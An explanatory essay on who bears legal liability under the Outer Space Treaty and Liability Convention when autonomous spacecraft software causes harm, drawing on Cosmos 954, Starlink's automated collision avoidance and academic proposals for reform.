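# Who is legally responsible when autonomous AI agents cause harm in space?

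## How space law makes States answerable for harm

International space law consists of the treaties and customary rules that govern activities in outer space. Under it, a State answers for the harm a spacecraft does, even if a private company owns the craft. The main rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which establishes the basic duties of States in space, and the Liability Convention of 1972, which sets out when a State must pay compensation for damage and how another State can claim it. Diplomats wrote both treaties for missions run by people, and neither mentions software. Some spacecraft now carry autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Such a system counts as an AI agent when it pursues a goal over many steps.

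Suppose that a company in State A owns a satellite that photographs the Earth. The company paid a firm in State B to launch it from State B's territory, and State A entered it on its national register. Two years later, the satellite's software receives warning of a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The software selects an avoidance manoeuvre and fires the thrusters without human approval. On its new path, the satellite hits a weather satellite that belongs to State C. Who must answer to State C for the damage: the company, the programmers, State A or State B?

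Under the treaties, State C's claim is against States A and B. The company and the programmers may face lawsuits under some country's domestic law, but they owe State C nothing under the Liability Convention. It is less clear that State C would win, because it must also prove fault for harm in orbit.

Most countries with an interest in space have accepted these rules. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty and 100 to the Liability Convention as of 1 January 2025. At least sixteen States were therefore bound by the treaty's general rule on liability but not by the convention's detailed one. Malaysia's delegation told a UN legal subcommittee in April 2026 that the country had ratified the Outer Space Treaty in October 2025, according to the session transcript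 in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. At the same session, the American delegation called the existing framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Four consecutive articles of the treaty matter here. The United Nations (2002) prints them in its collection of the space treaties.

Article VI makes States internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires States to ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. A private body's activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the "appropriate State". State A therefore had to license the company before launch and must keep overseeing the satellite for as long as it operates.

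Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, traces this arrangement to a bargain at the beginning of the space age. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space, while the United States wanted to let private companies take part. They agreed that companies could take part and that States would answer for them. The drafters left "national activities" and "appropriate State" undefined. Pedrazzi reads these terms broadly, so that both the State from whose territory a company works and the State of its nationality can qualify, and one private mission may have several responsible States. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article VI makes a State answer for everything its companies do in space or only for its own failures to authorize and supervise them.

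Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a State that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is internationally liable for damage the object does to another party to the treaty or to that party's people and companies. The rule covers damage on Earth, in the air and in outer space. It does not mention fault or settle what defences a State might raise.

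Under Article VIII, the State on whose register an object appears, called the State of registry, retains "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. Going into orbit does not change who owns the object. The 1975 Registration Convention allows only a launching State to be the State of registry, and if there are several launching States, they must agree which of them will register the object. The State of registry must then give the UN Secretary-General the names of the launching States, an identifying number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. It does not have to report who or what steers the object.

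Article IX requires States to conduct their space activities "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. If a State has reason to believe that an activity it or its nationals plan would cause potentially harmful interference with the space activities of other parties, it must consult them first. A State that fears interference from another party's plans may ask for consultation, but the article does not give it a veto.

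### Responsibility and liability

English speakers use "responsible" and "liable" almost interchangeably. In space law the two words belong to different articles and lead to different consequences.

The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules on State responsibility for all of international law. Under these rules, a State commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as an act of the State. Damage is not a general requirement. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules, explained in its commentary that the need for damage depends on the particular obligation.

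Under the ordinary attribution test, a State answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority and for people under its control, but not for a private company merely because the company has its nationality. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty departs from this test. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), written by a working group of lawyers, states that the article removes the problem of attributing private companies' conduct to the State, as long as that conduct counts as a national activity in outer space. This is the majority view, as Pedrazzi acknowledges, though he has defended a narrower reading.

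International liability is a duty to compensate, and it can exist even where nobody broke a rule. Pedrazzi describes its purpose as sharing equitably the damage from dangerous activities that benefit humankind. He adds that commentators are far from unanimous on whether liability for space objects is independent of wrongdoing. The treaties do little to settle this, since neither Article VII nor the Liability Convention explains how liability relates to responsibility under Article VI.

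One accident can involve both duties. If State A licensed the company and then ignored the satellite, it breached its duty of continuing supervision. Because Article VI does not require damage, State A would be responsible for that breach even if the two satellites had missed each other. Once they collide, State A also faces a claim for compensation. The two duties can also fall on different States. If the satellite had instead come down on a town in State C, State B would owe compensation because the rocket launched from its territory, even though State B never had any say in how the satellite flew and may have broken no rule.

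### Who is liable under the Liability Convention, and for what

The Liability Convention, which took almost a decade to negotiate, expands the single sentence of Article VII into a working scheme. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) reports that negotiators considered whether a claimant would have to show fault, how much a victim should receive, whether victims would first have to go to the courts of the State that harmed them, and how to keep talks between the two States from going on indefinitely. The Soviet Union negotiated with the United States through Hungary to avoid bargaining directly.

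Article I defines "damage" as death, injury or other harm to people's health, and loss of or damage to property, whether the property belongs to a State, a person, a company or an intergovernmental organization. The drafters mainly had in mind physical impact and the contamination that follows it. Pedrazzi considers it an open question whether the definition covers harm that a space object causes in other ways, such as through radio waves, but is more certain that the causal link must be fairly direct. Harm caused by a wrong signal from a navigation satellite, for example, fits the scheme badly.

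The same article gives only a partial definition of "space object". The term includes the object's component parts, the launch vehicle and its parts. Lawyers generally take it to cover dead satellites and fragments too, so a State stays liable for its debris. They have not settled whether something intangible can be a space object. That debate began with satellite navigation signals, and the International Institute of Space Law sees newer technologies reviving it.

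Only a launching State can be liable. A State becomes one in any of four ways:

- it launches the object;
- it procures the launch;
- the launch takes place from its territory;
- the launch takes place from its facility.

An attempted launch counts as a launch, so a rocket that explodes on its way up is covered. One object can easily have several launching States, which helps claimants. In the example, State B qualifies because the launch took place from its territory. State A qualifies because its company bought the launch, at least on the prevailing view that the company's purchase counts as the State's own under Article VI. State A has also put the satellite on its register, which only a launching State may do.

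"Procures" is the least certain word in the definition. Suggested meanings include requesting, financing or benefiting from a launch, or being the State whose nationals order it. During the negotiations, the United States proposed to include any State that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took "actively" to mean taking part in the decision to launch and "substantially" to mean taking part in a substantial portion of the project. The International Institute of Space Law quotes Japan's view that manufacturing the object, or giving technical help with its manufacture, was not enough by itself.

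The Convention never expressly mentions private launches, so some authors have concluded that it doesn't cover a company launching from the high seas, outside every State's territory. Most lawyers disagree, and treat the company's own State as the launching State. A launching State also keeps that status permanently. If the company sold its satellite in orbit to a buyer in another country, States A and B would remain liable for whatever the satellite did afterwards.

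### Two standards of liability

Liability under the Convention then depends on where the harm happens and what the object hits. Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant must prove the damage, its cause and the identity of the launching State, but not that anyone did anything wrong. Article III covers damage elsewhere to another launching State's space object, or to people and property on board. In those cases, the launching State is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or to "the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault, and lawyers dispute its meaning.

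In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, von der Dunk (2025) explained the division by what each side can be expected to know. People on the ground, and often their governments, may lack the technology to find out why a satellite fell on them, so having to prove the cause could defeat any claim. Spaceflight also looked close to what lawyers call an ultra-hazardous activity. Two States that operate spacecraft are closer to equals, and each has accepted the risks of orbit.

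| Where the harm happens | Standard | What the claimant State must prove |
|---|---|---|
| On the Earth's surface, or to an aircraft in flight (Article II) | Absolute liability | Damage, causation by a space object, and that the other State is a launching State of that object |
| Anywhere else, to another launching State's space object or to people or property on board (Article III) | Fault-based liability | All of the above, and the fault of that State or of persons for whom it is responsible |
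| Anywhere else, but not to or on board a space object | No rule in the Convention; Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty still applies | Damage, causation and launching State; Article VII names no standard of fault |

The last row covers a narrow set of cases, such as an injury to an astronaut on a spacewalk. Articles II and III do not cover that injury because the astronaut is neither on the Earth nor on board a spacecraft. The International Institute of Space Law notes that the wider wording of Article VII would cover it.

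Claimants bear a heavy burden of proof when damage occurs in orbit. The Convention does not shift this burden to the launching State, and the operator of the satellite that caused the damage usually has the evidence of what the satellite did and why.

### Several States, few defences

When two or more States jointly launch an object, Article V makes them jointly and severally liable. A State whose territory or facility is used for the launch counts as a participant. A claimant may collect the full compensation from any one of these States, and the State that pays can seek contributions from the others. The States may agree on how to divide the compensation among themselves, but their agreement cannot reduce what the victim may claim from each.

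Article IV covers harm to third States. If wreckage from the collision in the example fell on a farm in State D, the launching States of both satellites would be jointly and severally liable to State D. Their liability would be absolute because the harm happened on the ground. State D could claim full compensation from State C, even though State C's weather satellite had only followed its orbit. State C would then have to recover its money from the other side, in proportion to fault. If nobody could establish how far each side was at fault, they would share the cost equally. If the wreckage had instead struck a satellite of State D, State D would need to show that at least one of the two sides was at fault.

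Absolute liability has one exception. Under Article VI of the Convention, a launching State avoids liability to the extent it can prove that the claimant State, or people it represents, caused the damage through gross negligence or an intentional act or omission. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not enough, and the exception does not cover accidents that were nobody's fault. A launching State also loses this defence if the damage came from its own activities that broke international law, including the Outer Space Treaty, so a State that neglected its duties under that treaty may be unable to rely on the victim's recklessness to reduce what it owes.

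Article VII of the Convention excludes nationals of the launching State from its protection. If the company's satellite destroyed a State A citizen's house in State A, the owner would have no claim against State A under the Convention and would have to rely on domestic law. The article also excludes foreigners while they take part in operating the object, at any stage from launch to descent, and foreigners whom the launching State has invited to the immediate vicinity of a planned launch or recovery. The rationale is that absolute liability should protect outsiders, while people who work on a mission or come to watch it have accepted some of its danger.

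### How a claim proceeds

Only States can bring claims under the Convention. Article VIII allows a State to claim for its own losses and for those of its nationals, including its companies. If the victim's State of nationality does not claim, the State on whose territory the damage occurred may. If neither has claimed or announced that it will, a State where the victim permanently resides may. Li points out that a person whom no State chooses to represent gets nothing through the Convention.

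Such a person can still sue in the courts of the launching State. Article XI does not prevent this, and it does not require anyone to sue there before a State brings a claim. However, a State cannot pursue a claim under the Convention while the same damage is the subject of a case in those courts.

A State presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If it has no diplomatic relations with the launching State, it may ask another State to pass the claim on, or ask the UN Secretary-General to do so if the claimant and the launching State are both UN members. Under Article X, the claimant must present the claim within one year of the damage or of the identification of the liable launching State. A State that did not know of the damage, or could not tell whose object had caused it, has one year from learning the facts, but no more than one year from when it could reasonably have been expected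 to learn them. These deadlines apply even when the full extent of the harm is still unclear, but the claimant may revise its figures until one year after the extent becomes known.

Compensation under Article XII of the Liability Convention is meant to restore the victim to "the condition which would have existed if the damage had not occurred". The amount is determined under international law and "the principles of justice and equity", and the Convention sets no upper limit on it.

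If a year of negotiation does not settle the claim, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within two more months. A State cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair then sits alone. The Commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, and must publish its decision and reasons, normally within a year of being set up. A claimant that filed on the last permitted day could therefore wait about three and a half years after the accident for a decision.

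Even then, the Commission's decision is "final and binding" under Article XIX only if the parties have agreed to this. Otherwise the Commission issues a recommendation, which the parties must consider in good faith. Pedrazzi considers this the Convention's main flaw, because the rules on liability favour victims but the procedure for enforcing them depends on the consent of the liable State.

States have had little occasion to test the Liability Convention. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear power source, came down over northern and western Canada and scattered radioactive fragments across a vast uninhabited area. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day inside the time limit, and asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars. The debris had injured nobody and wrecked no buildings, so Canada claimed its search and cleanup costs, arguing that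 land strewn with lethal fragments was damaged property. The two governments settled by negotiation in April 1981. The Soviet Union paid about half the sum but never expressly accepted that it was liable under the Convention. No Claims Commission had met when Pedrazzi wrote in 2008, and in 2025 Li still described Cosmos 954 as the Convention's only application.

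## What spacecraft software already decides without a person

State A's satellite is imaginary, but thousands of real satellites carry similar steering software. The American company SpaceX operates more than 11,000 Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit and use onboard software to choose their avoidance manoeuvres. At many other operators, a person still makes the final decision. Before asking who is legally responsible for an automated manoeuvre, it helps to know which parts of the decision the software makes and which parts people settled beforehand.

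### From a warning to a manoeuvre

NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) divides the work into screening, risk assessment and mitigation. In practice an operator goes through about six steps, and people can intervene in most of them.

1. The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and keeps a catalogue of them. Operators send in the predicted paths of their own satellites, including planned manoeuvres. People decide whether to share these paths.
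2. The Space Force checks each path against the catalogue. If another object comes close enough, the operator receives a conjunction data message, which gives both objects' predicted positions at their closest approach and the uncertainty in each position.
3. The operator uses these figures and the objects' sizes to estimate the probability of collision. An analyst can reject data that are too old or too sparse to act on.
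4. The operator compares the estimate with a threshold that its staff chose in advance. NASA recommends acting above 1 in 10,000, the figure most of the industry accepts.
5. Above the threshold, the operator plans a manoeuvre. NASA advises cutting the probability to about 3 in a million without pushing any other conjunction over the threshold. Staff can contact the other operator, change the plan or call it off, up to the last point at which a manoeuvre would still work.
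6. The satellite fires its thrusters. After that, a person can only correct the result with another manoeuvre.

NASA has no formula for when to make a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. An early manoeuvre can be smaller, but if the operator waits, better tracking usually shows that no manoeuvre is needed.

People did much of this work at the European Space Agency (ESA) in 2019. According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), about two alerts per satellite per week needed detailed follow-up, which took an analyst hours. If the collision probability was above 1 in 10,000, several teams prepared a manoeuvre and checked that it would not make matters worse. On average, each satellite manoeuvred a little more than once a year.

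Starlink satellites do the equivalent work on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA and SpaceX, describes the procedure as it stood before a joint test planned for 2024. About every ten minutes, a satellite recalculates its position, looks 48 hours ahead and compares its path with the conjunction messages uploaded from the ground. If it finds a dangerous approach, its software tries new paths until one passes the safety test, then sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. A satellite in its working orbit typically carries out the manoeuvre within about five hours of settling the plan.

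SpaceX's staff may therefore have a few hours to object, but the satellite does not wait for their approval. They make their main decisions much earlier, when they set the threshold, write the search procedure and choose what data to upload. Hejduk and colleagues also warn that the word "autonomous" can mislead. In their view, if a satellite is in constant contact with the ground, it hardly matters whether the calculations are done on board or on the ground. It matters more whether other operators can learn of the plan in time.

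The collision probability is only an estimate. In April 2021, European trackers gave a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage a 1 in 5 chance of colliding, while other analysts put the chance at 1 in 50, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The objects passed each other safely. After a different close approach that year, the satellite company OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic system so that OneWeb could move, which SpaceX denied. According to SatNews (2021), both companies may have been sincere, since the four organizations tracking the satellites had produced different probabilities. Conflicting estimates and accounts could also make it hard for a State to prove what happened before a collision.

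### One manoeuvre every 76 seconds

SpaceX reports twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission, the American agency that licenses its satellites. In its filing of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026. The satellites move when the estimated probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also uses criteria based on how closely the objects will pass. The industry benchmark is 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times as high.

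Over 182 days, that comes to about 1,138 manoeuvres a day, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each, the work would take about 190 hours a day, or 24 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, which is still less than the analysis ESA described, it would take 142 shifts. A large company could hire that many people, so reviewing every manoeuvre would be expensive but possible. It is less clear whether ten minutes would be long enough to catch a bad decision.

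SpaceX's cautious threshold accounts for some of this workload. The company did not report how many of the encounters had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. Requiring human approval only above that level would probably leave far fewer cases to review.

The number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites has roughly quadrupled in eighteen months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports 50,666 in the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 in the following six. In Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says that Starlink satellites may make more than a million manoeuvres a year by 2030, or about one every 30 seconds.

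Lewis is more worried about the risk that remains after a successful manoeuvre. He puts it at about one in a million, which is negligible for a single encounter, but a million manoeuvres would carry about a 63% chance of at least one collision if these risks are independent. A satellite could therefore be lost even if the software followed its instructions every time. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that many manoeuvres are probably unnecessary. Nobody can yet predict how air drag will change with space weather, so satellites often use up fuel "dodging ghosts".

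SpaceX also disclosed 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. It attributed 19 to poor or late predictions of where the other object would be. Twelve of those involved inconsistent radar tracking, five involved newly launched objects that nobody had screened properly, and two involved other operators' satellites with inaccurate or missing flight data. The remaining three happened because the website that distributes conjunction messages went down. By SpaceX's account, the failures came from problems with the information reaching the software, which matters for liability because the people who supplied that information may work for a different company or State.

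### Is a probability permission to move?

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects that an automated system can treat an estimated collision probability as an order to manoeuvre. The software receives a message, calculates the probability, compares it with a threshold and plans a manoeuvre. Each step looks reasonable, but no one asks whether the software should be allowed to move the spacecraft in that case.

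Two encounters with the same collision probability may call for different responses, for example if one involves outdated tracking data or a spacecraft with a crew on board. A manoeuvre also uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can surprise another operator. Oktenli would therefore separate the evidence about where the objects are, the choice between possible responses, and the authority to carry one out. He thinks requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous at this scale. Instead, operators could authorize minor, reversible movements in advance and require stronger evidence or fresh human approval for larger ones. When the data get worse, the software should be allowed to do less, but it could still take the safest action that people had already approved for such conditions.

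One reply is that SpaceX gave permission when it chose 3 in 10 million. Oktenli largely accepts this, since he writes that human judgement survives in "code, configuration, and procurement choices" made months or years earlier. He objects mainly that staff may set a risk level without realizing that they have also delegated a power to act. That is a good reason to record who granted the power and on what terms, but it does not show that approval in advance is worse than approval on the day, especially if a tired analyst would have applied the same number. It also leaves open whether an operator that kept to its threshold can still be at fault.

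### When two automated satellites react to each other

Unlike a piece of debris, another working satellite may manoeuvre too. NASA cautions that if both operators respond to the same warning without talking to each other, their manoeuvres can put the satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved.

Automation makes this harder to prevent because the satellites can act faster than the warning system. The Space Force screens operators' planned paths every eight hours, while a Starlink satellite may plan and complete a manoeuvre in about five. Two such fleets could each plan around the other's old path and move before either received the new one. Hejduk and colleagues called this "simply not resolvable" under the arrangements of the time. An agreement that one fleet will always dodge doesn't fully solve the problem, since the other may be making a routine correction at the same moment.

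For now, SpaceX mostly avoids the problem by moving its own satellites. Under an agreement with NASA, it takes responsibility for every avoidance manoeuvre between their fleets, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them. Other operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits usually agree to act early and leave the final hours before a close approach to SpaceX. SpaceX reported that, outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months.

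Avoiding a collision depends on knowing where the other satellite will go. In six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). SpaceX also found that only about half of the other operators of manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths. Sayers (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that Chinese and Russian organizations are especially reluctant to share their flight paths, though some in the United States, Europe and Japan also withhold theirs. China's Thousand Sails fleet is expanding into orbits similar to Starlink's, so a collision between two automated fleets could easily lead to a claim between two States.

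NASA and SpaceX have tested one remedy with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres. Both operators sent their planned paths to a ground service that quickly screened them and let one side take responsibility for a conjunction. During the experiment, Starling planned and flew a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA and SpaceX work to improve coordination of space traffic*. Under the test plan, people would monitor the system, be able to shut it off, and handle any serious conjunction manually.

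### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Lawyers may use "autonomous" to describe quite different kinds of spacecraft software. If a satellite follows a fixed rule, an investigator can find the people who chose the rule and ask whether it was sensible. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so nobody wrote down the rule it applied, and the investigator must look at how its developers trained and tested it. People may have approved an agent's goal and some limits without foreseeing the steps it would take.

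Starlink's collision avoidance system is the clearest example of software in use that follows fixed rules. The software searches among possible paths, but people set the test a path must pass. The system also acts a little like an agent, because each satellite receives a small region of space to stay inside and works out the necessary manoeuvres itself.

Mars rovers have long needed some independence because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) lists machine vision, hazard assessment and navigation among the tasks that NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers perform on board. Machine vision can use hand-written geometry or learned recognition, so the term alone does not show which kind of software the rovers use. A clearer example of a learned model is Anthropic's language model Claude, which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used in December 2025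 to choose waypoints for two Perseverance drives. In this demonstration, the engineers checked the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars, and people could still reject the route.

Learned models have played a smaller part in steering spacecraft away from danger. Wang cites studies in which learned guidance performed well, but only in simulated landings. *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* describes a 2019 competition in which ESA gave entrants 187,000 past conjunction alerts and asked them to predict how the collision risk would develop. ESA's automated avoidance system was still a prototype on the ground in August 2025, when the agency's *CREAM* (2025) described preparations for trials in orbit. The prototype could already propose manoeuvres for operators to carry out, and ESA hoped it would eventually help operators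 negotiate whose spacecraft should move.

Starling comes closest to an agent. NASA's *What is Starling* credits the mission with the first general-purpose automated reasoning system on a spacecraft and the first fully distributed planning across several spacecraft. Its four satellites could work out together how to meet an objective without a person specifying each step. However, Starling was a technology test, and its planner had a much narrower job than the AI agents now in use on Earth. SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, says the company expects to launch satellites that run AI models as early as 2028, but a satellite can run a model without letting it control the thrusters.

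## Harm on Earth: must the launching State pay whatever the machine decided?

About a tonne of space debris falls to Earth every week, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026). *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026) reports that the chance of a casualty is low compared with everyday risks but has grown in recent years as traffic has increased. Software may eventually choose where much of this debris lands, since a satellite that can plan its own avoidance manoeuvres could also plan its own descent. Under the current Liability Convention, the launching State must pay if the software chooses badly and debris hits a house abroad. Lawyers disagree mostly about whether that should remain the rule.

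### Why autonomy makes no difference under Article II

Under Article II, a claimant need not prove fault, so it does not matter whether a controller on the ground or a computer program chose the spacecraft's path. In *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021) looked for gaps that autonomy might open in the space treaties. In a passage quoted by Li, they foresaw no particular difficulty with absolute liability, because States are liable for damage on the ground however autonomous their space objects are.

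Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It*, reaches the same result by going through the elements of a claim. He treats the software that operates a spacecraft, including any AI, as one of its component parts, so a satellite with AI on board is a space object like any other. A falling fuel tank is part of a space object whatever the legal status of the software that steered the spacecraft, so a victim on the ground can ignore the dispute among lawyers over whether anything intangible can be a space object.

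Causation does not seem to give the launching State a way out of liability for damage on the ground, even if nobody could have predicted the machine's decision. Lawyers usually require that the conduct be a link in the chain of events that led to the damage, and that the damage be a foreseeable or fairly direct result. For harm in orbit, the claimant must connect the damage to somebody's fault, and this chain could break because a learned model may do something its developers could not have predicted. Liability for harm on the ground does not depend on fault. Chatzipanagiotis looks only at the link between the spacecraft's behaviour and the damage, and the model's choice is part of that behaviour. It is foreseeable that a falling satellite might destroy a building.

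The Convention's only defence is gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side, so a launching State cannot avoid liability by showing that the software was well designed or that nobody could have stopped it in time. According to the preamble, which Pedrazzi quotes, damage may sometimes occur "notwithstanding the precautionary measures to be taken". The drafters therefore expected launching States to pay for some accidents that happened despite precautions.

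At least one government has described its duty in these terms. In July 1979, as the American space station Skylab was about to fall, NASA's general counsel promised that the United States would pay for any damage. According to *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. The station scattered tons of debris across the Australian desert, but nobody reported any harm and Australia made no claim.

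To avoid this result, a State would have to challenge the treaty itself. Wedenig (2025) argues in *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty* that highly advanced AI could amount to a fundamental change of circumstances, which in international law sometimes allows a State to suspend or leave a treaty. However, the conditions are strict, and leaving a treaty does not normally cancel liability for accidents that have already happened.

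### Cosmos 954

Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 shows that a claimant needs to know little about what went wrong on board. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 18 September 1977 with a nuclear reactor fuelled by enriched uranium. Within weeks the satellite was behaving abnormally, and in January 1978 it broke up over Canada.

*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), reprinted by the Japanese space agency JAXA, contains the agreement that ended the dispute and Canada's statement of claim. By Canada's account, the Soviet Union gave no warning that the satellite was coming down. After the crash, the Soviet ambassador said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed in the atmosphere, and that any pollution on the ground would be insignificant. Searchers then found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan,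 and all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive. Canada had asked the ambassador a list of questions on the day of the crash and repeated them several times. It received some answers in March and more at the end of May.

The search and clean-up, called Operation Morning Light, lasted until mid-October. Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent:

| | Cost to Canada (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
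|---|---|---|
| First phase, 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| Second phase, 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Schwartz and Berlin explain the gap by noting that Canada counted only its incremental costs, meaning those above what it would have paid for the same staff and equipment anyway. It also did not ask for interest, and it left out about 3 million dollars that the United States had spent helping with the search.

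Canada mainly argued that contaminated land was damaged property under Article II of the Liability Convention. It also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and, according to Lee and Sproule's *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1988), on the agreement on rescuing astronauts and returning space objects. Under general international law, Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering Canada's airspace and leaving debris on its land, and that absolute liability had become a general principle for very risky activities. Schwartz and Berlin found the sovereignty argument extremely weak, and incompatible with the Convention in any case.

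The two governments settled in 1981 for C$3 million, just over a fifth of what Canada had spent. Because the Soviet Union did not admit liability, lawyers can cite the settlement as an example of how States resolve such claims, but not as a ruling on what Article II means. The settlement also left some doubt about whether contamination of empty land counts as damage. Pedrazzi considers that the UN General Assembly resolved this doubt in 1992, when it adopted principles on nuclear power in space under which compensation includes the cost of search, recovery and clean-up. But the principles are not formally binding and cover only nuclear power sources.

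Canada had to prove where the debris came from, and Soviet officials admitted that it came from Cosmos 954. Canada did not try to prove why the satellite had failed or whether Soviet engineers had been careless, so it could have presented the same claim if a computer program had brought the satellite down.

The only recorded claim under the Convention is the one over Cosmos 954, according to both Li and *From orbit to courtroom*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Neither source covers 2026, and a recent claim might not be public yet because claims go through diplomatic channels.

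Debris sometimes causes damage, despite the lack of claims. Pieces of a SpaceX rocket damaged electrical equipment and a concrete block in Poland. Universe Today explains that the owner could not claim under the Convention himself, so Poland would have to claim against the United States. Governments may think a small loss is not worth the diplomatic trouble. The Orange County Bar Association's *Who Pays When You Get Hit by Space Debris* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of Canada declining to pursue the United States over one person's property. The Convention also does not cover harm to a launching State's own nationals, so when space debris damaged a family's house in Florida in March 2024, the family sought compensation directly from NASA and accepted a settlement.

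### Li's case for changing the rule

Li accepts that launching States are absolutely liable today, but he doubts that the reasons for the rule will still hold with AI. When States negotiated the Convention, governments ran almost all space missions and controlled them directly. They could take precautions, and the prospect of paying gave them a reason to do so. They also received the benefits of spaceflight, so it seemed fair for them to bear its costs.

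Private companies now build and fly many spacecraft, and AI systems can make decisions that no official directs or fully predicts. Bratu, Makapela and colleagues write in *Space Liability* that human control is slowly decreasing and that some deep-space missions will be possible only without it. Li argues that the threat of liability does less to make a decision safe when the State has little influence over it. He also thinks that victims on the ground no longer lack information as they did in 1972, because companies and regulators publish findings about accidents, such as those from investigations of failures by the launch companies Rocket Lab and SpaceX. He adds that experience has made launches and re-entries safer, and that many more countries now take part in spaceflight.

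His argument about control is weaker than it seems. A State that merely hosts a launch is also liable, so absolute liability has never depended on control over each decision. A State also has considerable influence over a machine it does not steer, because it can refuse a licence, demand more tests, or require the operator to put a person in charge before re-entry. If it must pay for every accident on the ground, it has reason to consider all of these measures and whether the flight is worth the risk.

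The claim about information is also doubtful. A published summary of a rocket failure would do little to explain why a learned model selected one descent path over another. Investigators would probably need the model, its training data and the flight logs, which the operator and its suppliers usually hold. Li himself writes, when discussing harm in orbit, that AI decisions can be hard to decipher. If so, AI gives victims on the ground a stronger reason to want a rule that does not require them to prove fault.

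His point about safety may be right for a single flight, but the total risk can still rise if there are enough flights, as David reports. Wider participation in spaceflight doesn't help much either, because someone hit by debris may live in a country with no space programme and may have had no part in the decision to fly.

### When a certified program fails

Li proposes that a launching State be absolutely liable for harm on the ground only if the AI system on board had not been properly certified for use in space. If the State had taken due care in approving the system, the claimant would have to prove fault under new standards of care.

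Li would keep the present rule until countries establish guidelines for certifying these systems and those guidelines gain wide acceptance. The guidelines would cover the systems' safety and reliability, the transparency of their decisions, and safeguards that let people override some of those decisions. So Li and Chatzipanagiotis would give the same answer for an accident that happened tomorrow. Li's change would also require amending the Convention, and Chatzipanagiotis considers amending the space treaties unrealistic because States are so reluctant even to discuss binding rules.

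To see what the change would mean for a victim, suppose the company in State A retires its satellite. A re-entry program on board compares several descent paths and picks one that should drop the surviving pieces into the ocean. The satellite breaks up earlier than predicted, and a fuel tank destroys a warehouse in State D. The building was worth $4 million and the goods inside another $1 million. The owner also loses $500,000 in business while the warehouse is rebuilt.

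Under the present rule, State D must first show that the tank came from this satellite. Tracking data and markings on the wreckage could establish that. Canadian searchers, for example, found Cyrillic letters on a piece of Cosmos 954. The destroyed warehouse and goods count as property damage. Because States A and B are both launching States, State D can demand the full $5 million from either.

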